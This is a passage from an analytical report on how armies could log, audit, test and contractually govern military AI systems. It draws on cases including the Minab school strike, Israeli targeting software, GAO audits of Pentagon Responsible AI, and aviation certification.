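Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and *H* is the hash function. Suppose the officer's approval is record 40 of 100, and someone later changes her six seconds to sixty. The altered record no longer matches *h*₄₀. If the forger recalculates *h*₄₀, then *h*₄₁ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

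A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all 61 hashes. The army therefore has to give some of them to someone else, for example by sending the latest hash to an inspector every minute. A rewritten log would then not match the inspector's copy. Neither would a log with its last ten records cut off, which would otherwise look valid. The inspector can hold the hashes for years without learning anything about the classified records behind them.

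The chain proves only that nobody has changed the records since the inspector received a hash. It can't prove that a record was true when the software wrote it, that the software recorded everything, or that the person who approved the strike was the owner of the login. If an enemy fooled the camera with a decoy, or an analyst entered the wrong coordinates, the records will contain the error and still pass the inspector's check.

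### When the drone does not come back

Storage is rarely the problem. Compressed video at 5 megabits per second, recorded for ten hours, takes up

5 × 36,000 ÷ 8 = 22,500 megabytes, or 22.5 gigabytes.

That fits on a fingernail-sized memory card. The detector's own records take even less space. At ten detections a second and a kilobyte each, ten hours of records take up 0.36 gigabytes.

A large surveillance aircraft returns with its memory card, but an expendable attack drone destroys its card when it hits the target. A 20-minute flight produces only 0.75 gigabytes of video, but the drone has to transmit it during the flight or it is lost. Jamming can block that transmission, and it is also a main reason for using autonomous drones, as in Ukraine. An army therefore relies on autonomy most in the conditions where it can save the fewest records.

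A smaller record may still get through. A 200-kilobyte still image, with its score and the detector's version, would take 16 seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second. The drone could send it when it selects a target, before the final approach. If that fails, the army still has what it recorded before launch, including the software version, the settings, the permitted area and the name of the person who authorised the flight.

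Fielding conditions should therefore differ by type of system. They could require complete records from the surveillance aircraft. For the expendable drone, they could require the launch record in every case and the still image whenever a link exists, with a stricter limit on targets and areas when there is no link. Requiring full video from every weapon would exclude most cheap drones, and commanders at war would probably ignore the rule.

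### Models that change, and answers that vary

Replaying a decision requires the exact version of the model that ran. For image detectors, keeping every version is easy. A 200-megabyte detector updated weekly for five years would leave 260 versions, totaling 52 gigabytes.

Large language models take more space to store and raise harder questions of ownership. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so an army that received a new model of that size from each of eight suppliers every month would accumulate about 96 terabytes a year. A defence ministry can afford that, but suppliers may not want to leave copies of every version with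 a customer, because the weights are their most valuable secret.

Even the right version of a model may not produce the same output again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different plans. Software can store the starting number for its random choices, called the seed, and reuse it in a replay, but rounding may still cause differences. The order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from an idle one. The tiny difference that results can change one word, after which the rest of the text diverges.

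In that case, investigators can run the prompt many times and count how often the model recommends the recorded target. If it does so in 240 of 300 runs, the recommendation was typical of the model. If it never does, investigators can be 95% confident that the model recommends that target less than 1% of the time, and they would suspect either a rare accident or a false record. The contract could instead require a mode in which the software always performs its calculations in the same order, though this may make it slower.

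### When several firms built the system

One recommendation may depend on a camera from one firm, a detector from another, a mapping platform from a third and a language model from a fourth. If five components each keep a complete record 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the joint record is complete only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Even when the record is complete, a three-second difference between two logs' clocks may leave an investigator unable to tell whether the officer approved the strike before or after the label changed.

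Assaad and Hepworth warn that a platform may work on its own but fail as part of a larger system. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) examines the people responsible for connecting the parts. It distinguishes these integrators, who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing technology and procedures, from the developers who create the system and the people who use it. Integrators include project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. The article is about decisions to go to war, but a headquarters that recommends strikes has the same connections between AI and existing technology and procedures.

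Their example of what happens without integrators is a 2025 group chat on the messaging app Signal, in which senior American officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen. The officials accidentally included a journalist because one official's iPhone had stored the wrong number for a contact after an automatic suggestion. The encryption worked as designed, so an auditor who examined only the app's security would have found nothing wrong.

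According to the 2025 preprint *Integrators at War*, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" when a system fails, because they overlook the integrators. An army could counter this by making one integrator answerable for the joint record. That person would give each recommendation a single identifier across all the components, keep the components' clocks aligned, and check that the suppliers' logs can be matched with one another.

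### Choices in the design of an audit

Someone still has to decide who examines the records, when, and against what standard. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) describe these as choices between values, which an army can't settle on technical grounds alone. Their paper, *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, reviews the research on AI governance and received funding from Britain's defence ministry.

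Audits before fielding are better at making developers comply with a rule than reports after use, which are better at justifying decisions to the public. Blanchard and colleagues note that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, in its guidelines, asks for audit plans during development but schedules the audits only for the deployment stage. By then it may be too late to add a missing recorder.

Auditors also have to choose what to measure. They can easily count error rates and missing log entries, but people may then work to improve those numbers instead of their conduct. If auditors flag every approval that takes less than ten seconds, operators may learn to wait ten seconds before clicking. Auditors would discover this through interviews and observation, not from a log of times.

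Armies must also choose between internal and external auditors. Blanchard and colleagues quote the complaint that an organisation which "marks its own homework" can't claim to be trustworthy, but they also cite work in favour of internal auditors, who usually have more access. International commitments provide for little outside access. Under the Political Declaration on military AI, which West says 54 states had endorsed by 2024, documentation should be "auditable by their relevant defense personnel".

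Secrecy limits outside review because a full record of a strike may reveal what a sensor can detect. An army can give some outsiders security clearances, as it already does for contractors. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that when officials can't disclose information, they should at least disclose the criteria they used to decide.

They also distinguish the transparency of a finished system from the transparency of its development, which they equate with traceability. A strike log covers only the finished system in use. To find out why the detector reacts to canvas, investigators would also need to know who chose the training photographs, for what purpose, and who judged them good enough.

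An army can test all of this before fielding by staging an incident. Organisers could fly the drone on a range, plant an error somewhere in the chain, destroy the drone, and ask a team from outside the programme to find the error within a week. The team would learn whether the logs match, whether the old version still runs, and whether anyone refuses to hand over a file.

### The school in Minab

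The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest case so far. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that is powered by Palantir's software and included Anthropic's language model Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

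On the first day, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security, a law journal, describes those buildings as a lawful military target.

The evidence that an American strike hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) assembled satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that pointed to US responsibility, and reported that the military's internal investigation had reached the same preliminary finding. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment supported this finding within a week.

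How the school came to be on the target list is less certain, because most of the account comes from unnamed sources. CNN's reporting, as summarised in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, describes two databases. One dates from the 1980s and relies on manual entry, and the other is an AI-supported replacement that is years behind schedule. Both showed alerts that the site's information needed updating. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school, but the record was more than ten years old. Analysts preparing for the war had first updated the records for moving targets and immediate threats.

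An analyst had noted the change in another digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official database. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) cites reports that an analyst raised concerns as early as 2019 but officials kept revalidating the school as a military target. CNN's sources say senior commanders, whose approval the system required, bypassed the warnings to save time. The Pentagon has not confirmed this.

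If these accounts are right, investigators learned why the strike happened from ordinary records (the date of the target entry, the analyst's note, the warning and the approval) and did not have to explain a neural network. Those records would have been even more useful before the strike. A system could, for example, block a target from being added to a strike list if its record is older than a set limit, unless a named officer writes down a reason. It could also automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, an idea described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

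Claude's part in the strike, if any, is still unknown. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Kaine described the school as part of a preselected list, which fits that view because the entry would have existed before the software ranked anything. But software could have moved the school up the list, or summarised its file without mentioning the warning.

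A log of what Maven sent to Claude about each target, and what Claude returned, would probably settle the question. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the campaign largely performed as programmed. Even if that is true, the system as a whole may still be at fault, because software that works as programmed will recommend a school as a target if it is given an outdated, ten-year-old record.

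### Records that few people can see

The Minab investigation also shows how a military can have records without being auditable. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but sources told Cohen that Central Command had "locked down" the results and let only a handful of officers see them. An officer from outside the command reportedly submitted the findings in April. As of early July, leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence.

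A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage because the case needed one unattached to any agency that had a role in the strike. The reason has some merit. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third stage and, as The Decoder points out, also oversees both databases, so it would have been reviewing its own work. But the outside officer's report went back to Central Command, which had carried out the campaign and kept the report for further examination.

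The agency's analysts also had reason to be careful. A year earlier, their third-stage assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim of complete success, and their director lost his job after the assessment became public. An internal auditor who can expect such a response is a weak safeguard, even with good logs.

In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings. Trump said of the investigation, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Experts commissioned by the UN's main human rights body had meanwhile found, without the report, "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including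 the one on the school, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would apply, and access to the targeting records could strengthen or weaken the finding.

Minab received this attention because so many children died. Most mistakes in a campaign of 13,000 strikes would be much harder to notice. Auditors could look for them by reviewing a random sample of strikes. If 2% of the strikes had relied on badly outdated records, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But this requires people to read the files, and Harici reports that cuts before the war had reduced Central Command's specialists in civilian harm from ten to one full-time employee.

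### Target recommendations in Gaza

Even less is public about Israel's systems. The Israeli military acknowledges using software called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help produce targets quickly. The claims about Lavender, which reportedly identifies suspected militants, rest mainly on testimony. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also described the 20-second approvals. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

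The two sides mainly disagree about what happened. A log would show how long each officer looked at each name, what else the officer opened before deciding, and whether a name went from the database to a strike without further research. It would also show who chose the score at which a person counted as a militant, which matters if Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders had agreed on a confidence level in advance. The 10% figure is harder to check, because investigators would have to find out who the people on the list really were.

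No outside investigator is known to have seen such logs, but one finding based on documents came from a supplier. In September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, following press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft relied on its own business records, including those on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, and did not open its customer's files. Such records can support a claim about surveillance, but they can't show whether any particular strike relied on an intercepted call.

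### Who can inspect or alter the model

AI suppliers may see even less than Microsoft did. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. If that was true, the company that understands the model best could not help investigate the strike without records from the Pentagon.

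The Pentagon worried that Anthropic had too much influence. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it tried to enforce limits on how the military used Claude. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic could influence the next version it delivered, but the ruling does not establish that it could change a model already running on a classified network.

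A supplier can therefore shape a model without seeing how officers use it. The army has the prompts, the outputs and the approvals, while the supplier has the training records, the engineers and often the only copies of old versions. Neither can fully reconstruct a decision without the other. The army can check for unapproved changes by itself, by comparing the fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved one each time it starts. This requires access to the weights, so the army can't check a model that runs only on the supplier's servers.

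The contract has to cover the rest. It could require the supplier to preserve every version the army has used, answer investigators' questions, and deposit the weights with a third party that releases them only for an investigation. Some suppliers will object that this would endanger their trade secrets. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, which Blanchard and colleagues quote, call it "a red flag" if a vendor refuses outside or government audits without a very compelling reason. The Pentagon can act on that advice more easily now that it has eight suppliers on its classified networks instead of one, provided it asks for access before it signs.

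## Are conditions enforced before systems are fielded?

A truck detector could be fielded despite failing a test that allows its label to change in at most four of 200 scenes. To enforce such a condition, an army needs a measurable threshold, a tester independent of the programme, an official with the power to refuse fielding, and a written record of every exception. If the supplier runs the test, it can choose easy scenes. If nobody can refuse, a failing score doesn't stop the system from being fielded. If exceptions aren't recorded, outsiders can't tell whether the condition is still in force.

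### Ten projects at the Pentagon

The most detailed public evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for putting its 2020 ethical principles into practice. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The ten were the five military services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their projects included automatic target recognition and software agents.

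The auditors compared the projects with six "tenets" that the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out in a 2021 memo. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow them, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), but the answers were uneven:

- Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
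- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring.
- Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not.
- Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards actual oversight activities.

The answer about requirements matters most for a condition on fielding, because a system can only fail a requirement that has been written down. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add one, but the tenets don't oblige them to. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document behind the tenets is "a memo" and "not a department instruction".

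According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers were not transparent about their proprietary models' data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place.

GAO warns against generalising from the survey, which covered ten projects. The department had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if the auditors had drawn the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. The survey also took place before the January 2026 strategy, so the answers mostly describe how projects ran before Hegseth told the department to put speed first.

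### The office in charge

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), oversees this work. The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to ease policy barriers. Those aims can conflict when a system fails its assessment. The division leaves execution to the services and agencies, so any refusal to field a system would have to come from them.

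In 2023 the department authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026, and officials doubted they would fill the rest during the current restructuring.

The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contains 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and appointing a lead official in each component. Staff had finished 35 of them by April 2026. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on competing tasks, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told the auditors that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

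These weaknesses began before the present administration. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO was overdue in producing its AI policy and that the delay had left the rest of the department unclear about the CDAO's role.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed by email, but a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too little time to judge its response. An older GAO recommendation provides better evidence. GAO had recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and in September 2025 that recommendation was still open and the Pentagon had sent no update.

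Suppose one specialist needs two weeks to check the evidence for a project and can therefore check about 22 projects a year. Three specialists would need almost six years to check 378 projects, and ten would need about 21 months. Suppliers would have replaced many of the models by then.

### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The services' own test organisations run most of the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the Secretary and to Congress, which can make a bad result hard to hide. A major programme can't go into full-rate production until the office has reported, but the office has no veto.

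In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and give up its contractors, saying some of its work was redundant. The administration also proposed the two-thirds cut to its budget. The services can still run trials without the office, but fewer people will be left to notice when a test plan leaves out dusk or canvas-covered farm trucks. Machine-learned software needs more of this scrutiny than a missile does, partly because each update can change where it makes errors. The office's legal role also centres on major programmes, so it may never review a cheap drone or a language model bought as a service.

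The damage from weak testing multiplies with the damage from lenient officials. Let *t* be the chance that testers find a serious fault, and *r* the chance that officials act on the finding instead of waiving it. The condition then stops this share of faulty systems:

*t* × *r*

If testers find 90% of faults and officials enforce 90% of the findings, the requirement stops 81% of faults. If testers find only half as many faults, it stops about 41%, and if officials also waive half the findings, about 23%. Halving a testing office's staff doesn't necessarily halve the faults it finds, because managers can concentrate on the most dangerous programmes. But if either rate is very low, raising the other can't make up for it.

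### Specification, contract and acceptance

Goussac and Boulanin, who work with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), see procurement as the point where states can turn their principles into obligations. For the truck detector, the specification would include the limit of four changed labels in 200 scenes. The contract would require the supplier to open its training data to testers, keep old versions and repair a failing model at its own expense. The army would accept delivery only after outside testers had run the detector on scenes the supplier had never seen.

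It is much harder to find out whether any state does this. Goussac and Boulanin interviewed officials, held a closed workshop and studied the published policies of Ukraine, the United States and Britain. They concluded that how states apply their commitments in faster procurement "remains difficult to establish". Britain's procurement model, for instance, contains no explanation of how the commitment to responsible AI should affect a purchase.

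American auditors have seen more of the contracts themselves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases in four departments, covering 44 contracts and agreements. One of the purchases was Maven, the targeting and intelligence platform later used against Iran. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the auditors that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities quickly. Because the requirements were vague, the agency found that it could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. It has since added metrics and performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

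Data rights caused similar trouble. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting officers to work out which rights the government needed, and still wanted more training afterwards. In a civilian case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial images, but could not share its outputs with other agencies because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract. A military investigator could similarly lack the rights to a supplier's training records.

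The contract also determines whether anyone can test the system later. FEMA bought a different tool, a language model for disaster planning, under an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Under the existing contract, FEMA could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed flexible agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These fall outside the usual purchasing regulations, and GAO had earlier found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

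In April 2025, White House budget officials issued guidance telling agencies to test AI on data that the supplier can't access and that resembles the data the system will process in use. The guidance exempts national security systems, but a defence ministry could copy this testing requirement. In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon promised a toolkit that was to include standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

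The auditors did find a case in which the military turned down an AI supplier. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on its planned XM-30 combat vehicle, and one proposal priced the licence at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected it and looked for cheaper terms. Officials can evidently refuse an AI supplier, but in this case they had a price to compare with their budget. A requirement that the system be "appropriately transparent" would not have given them a comparable figure.

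However, a refusal on transparency grounds might go unrecorded. None of the four departments required staff to record lessons from AI purchases, even abandoned ones. FEMA's staff found that their damage software struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and told the supplier but wrote nothing down. A soldier who learned that a detector confuses farm trucks with army lorries could easily do the same, leaving the next unit to discover the problem for itself.

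### Britain and Ukraine

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report from Britain's Ministry of Defence, lists 17 organisations, including the Army and the ministry's police force, that have each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each officer submits an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage".

These officers make sure that procedures exist, but they do not act as "developers, testers, or certifiers". Project leaders manage most risks locally and pass the more serious ones upwards. Britain therefore has someone to hold responsible for the process, but it has not created an independent tester with the power to refuse approval. The MOD also counts as a success that its 2024 directive lets teams take AI projects forward with more confidence. That may well be true, but a condition that works should sometimes make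 teams less confident about going ahead.

Suppliers to the ministry now have clearer instructions. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes a handbook from Britain's Defence AI Centre with templates for "model cards", which summarise a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and "system cards", which cover the system around it. A tester could check a detector against its card, so the card is a good place for the list of known failures that operators need. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

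Ukraine requires a review before a product can receive funding or go on sale through Brave1, the state body that runs its online weapons catalogue. The reviewers reportedly check for compliance with Ukrainian law, the law of war and NATO-compatible standards. They can refuse a product, which keeps it out of the catalogue. But Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how the review works, and Ukraine does not appear to publish how many products it rejects.

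There seems to be no public case of British or Ukrainian officials delaying, changing or refusing an AI system because it was too opaque. Officials may have kept such cases secret, or suppliers may have fixed the problem before anyone had to refuse. One way to find out would be through the case studies that Britain's AI ethics advisers proposed, according to MOD's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). These would describe how projects had applied the ethical principles, including the trade-offs and who made the decisions. Even one account of a changed design would be better evidence than 17 statements that procedures are in place.

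### Exceptions in practice

The United States has the most formal route for exceptions, at least for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon must now notify Congress when it waives a senior review. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board has no comparable public register. Public sources do not show how many exceptions either route has produced, so outsiders cannot tell how common they are.

The Minab strike suggests how an exception can go wrong in use. If commanders bypassed the warnings about old records, as CNN's sources say, the safeguard worked until someone had to accept a delay.

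An exception is easier to control if it expires, because one with no end date can last as long as the weapon. A commander might urgently need the truck detector after it has failed the background test, and a minister could reasonably allow its use for 90 days over terrain where it has performed well. The record should give the failed result, the reason for the exception, the limits on use and the name of the person who agreed. After 90 days the detector would come out of service unless it had passed the test or someone had signed a renewal.

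### Readiness levels and tiers of risk

Engineers already grade new technology on a scale of nine Technology Readiness Levels, from basic principles to a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey argue that the scale misses what makes AI risky. A detector could reach level 7, which requires a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on images unlike those in its training data.

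They would add five criteria:

- *alignment*, or whether the system keeps to its commanders' goals and rules;
- *justified confidence*, meaning test evidence for its reliability;
- *governance*, which includes version control, audits and contract terms on data rights;
- *data readiness*, or whether the training and test data suit the mission;
- *human readiness*, covering operators' training and understanding.

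A system has to reach the minimum on each criterion, because an average can hide a failure. If assessors scored the detector 5 out of 5 on four criteria and 1 on data readiness, it would have a high average of 4.2, even though its training data might not include any farm trucks.

Browne and Bailey admit that deciding what counts as aligned "enough" is partly a value judgement, and that testers may need thousands of simulated missions to build confidence. Their criteria have no pass marks, so an army that adopted only the headings would replace one undefined term, "appropriate", with another, "ready". Transparency has no gate of its own, so assessors would have to write it into the others, for instance by making access to the model a minimum requirement for governance.

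Applying all five gates to every program would overwhelm the few people available. The White House's purchasing guidance suggests a way to ration them, by asking agencies to identify "high-impact" uses early and tell bidders what transparency and documentation these will require. A military version might look like this, with the details invented:

| What the software does | Who tests it | Who can grant an exception, and for how long |
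|---|---|---|
| Searches or summarises office documents | The programme's own staff | The programme manager, for a year |
| Marks vehicles for a person to check | Testers from outside the programme | The head of the service's test organisation, for six months |
| Recommends targets, or selects and attacks them | Testers from outside the service | A deputy minister, for 90 days, with notice to the legislature |

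If 60 of the Pentagon's 378 uses belonged in the bottom row, even three specialists could check the evidence for all of them within a year. Programme managers would have a strong incentive to place their software higher in the table, so someone else should assign the tier. The tier should also depend on the use rather than the product, because a language model bought for office work moves to the bottom row once an officer uses it to rank targets.

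### Paperwork, and what airworthiness adds

Critics can object that conditions turn into paperwork. In their view, staff learn which phrases satisfy a reviewer, contractors sell completed templates, and the weapon doesn't change. Wood's "check box" is one version of this complaint, and the most painful example is a British military aircraft.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the supposedly independent adviser had signed off the work without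 reading the contractor's reports.

Britain responded by setting up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. Civil aviation had relied on outside regulators for decades, and it has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and pilot training account for part of that improvement, but regulators made airlines adopt many of those changes.

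Airworthiness rules have all four things a condition needs. The American aviation regulator, for example, sets numerical limits on dangerous failures, reviews the evidence, can withhold a certificate or ground a fleet, and publishes its decisions on exemptions. The system fails when one of these weakens. The regulator had left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. It then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, at enormous cost to Boeing. The Responsible AI Division seems unlikely to take similar action against a supplier.

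Certification problems also led Germany to abandon the Euro Hawk, a large surveillance drone, in 2013, after it had spent more than €500 million on the aircraft. Officials estimated that certifying it for European airspace would cost another €500–600 million. One reported obstacle was that the American side had not supplied all the technical documents the certifiers needed. The manufacturers disputed the reports about cost. The case did not concern AI, but it comes close to a refusal on grounds of transparency. Germany might have saved much of the money by demanding those documents earlier.

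The technical side of airworthiness carries over less well to military AI. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. To demonstrate that by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying. Regulators therefore judge software by how engineers built it. In the most critical programs, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They can't match a neural network's weights to requirements in this way. An army could copy the regulator's independence and powers, but it would still need to test the system's behaviour, as in the test with changed backgrounds, instead of inspecting code.

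Certified aircraft also change slowly, and a significant modification needs approval before the aircraft flies with it. If an army applied that rule literally to a detector with weekly updates, either the updates would stop or everyone would ignore the rule. For AI in medical devices, the US regulator can approve a plan in advance that specifies which changes the manufacturer may make and how it must test them. An army could agree on a similar plan when it first accepts the detector. Outside testers would keep the test scenes. A new version that passed would go to the drones the same day, and if it failed, the crews would keep flying with the old one.
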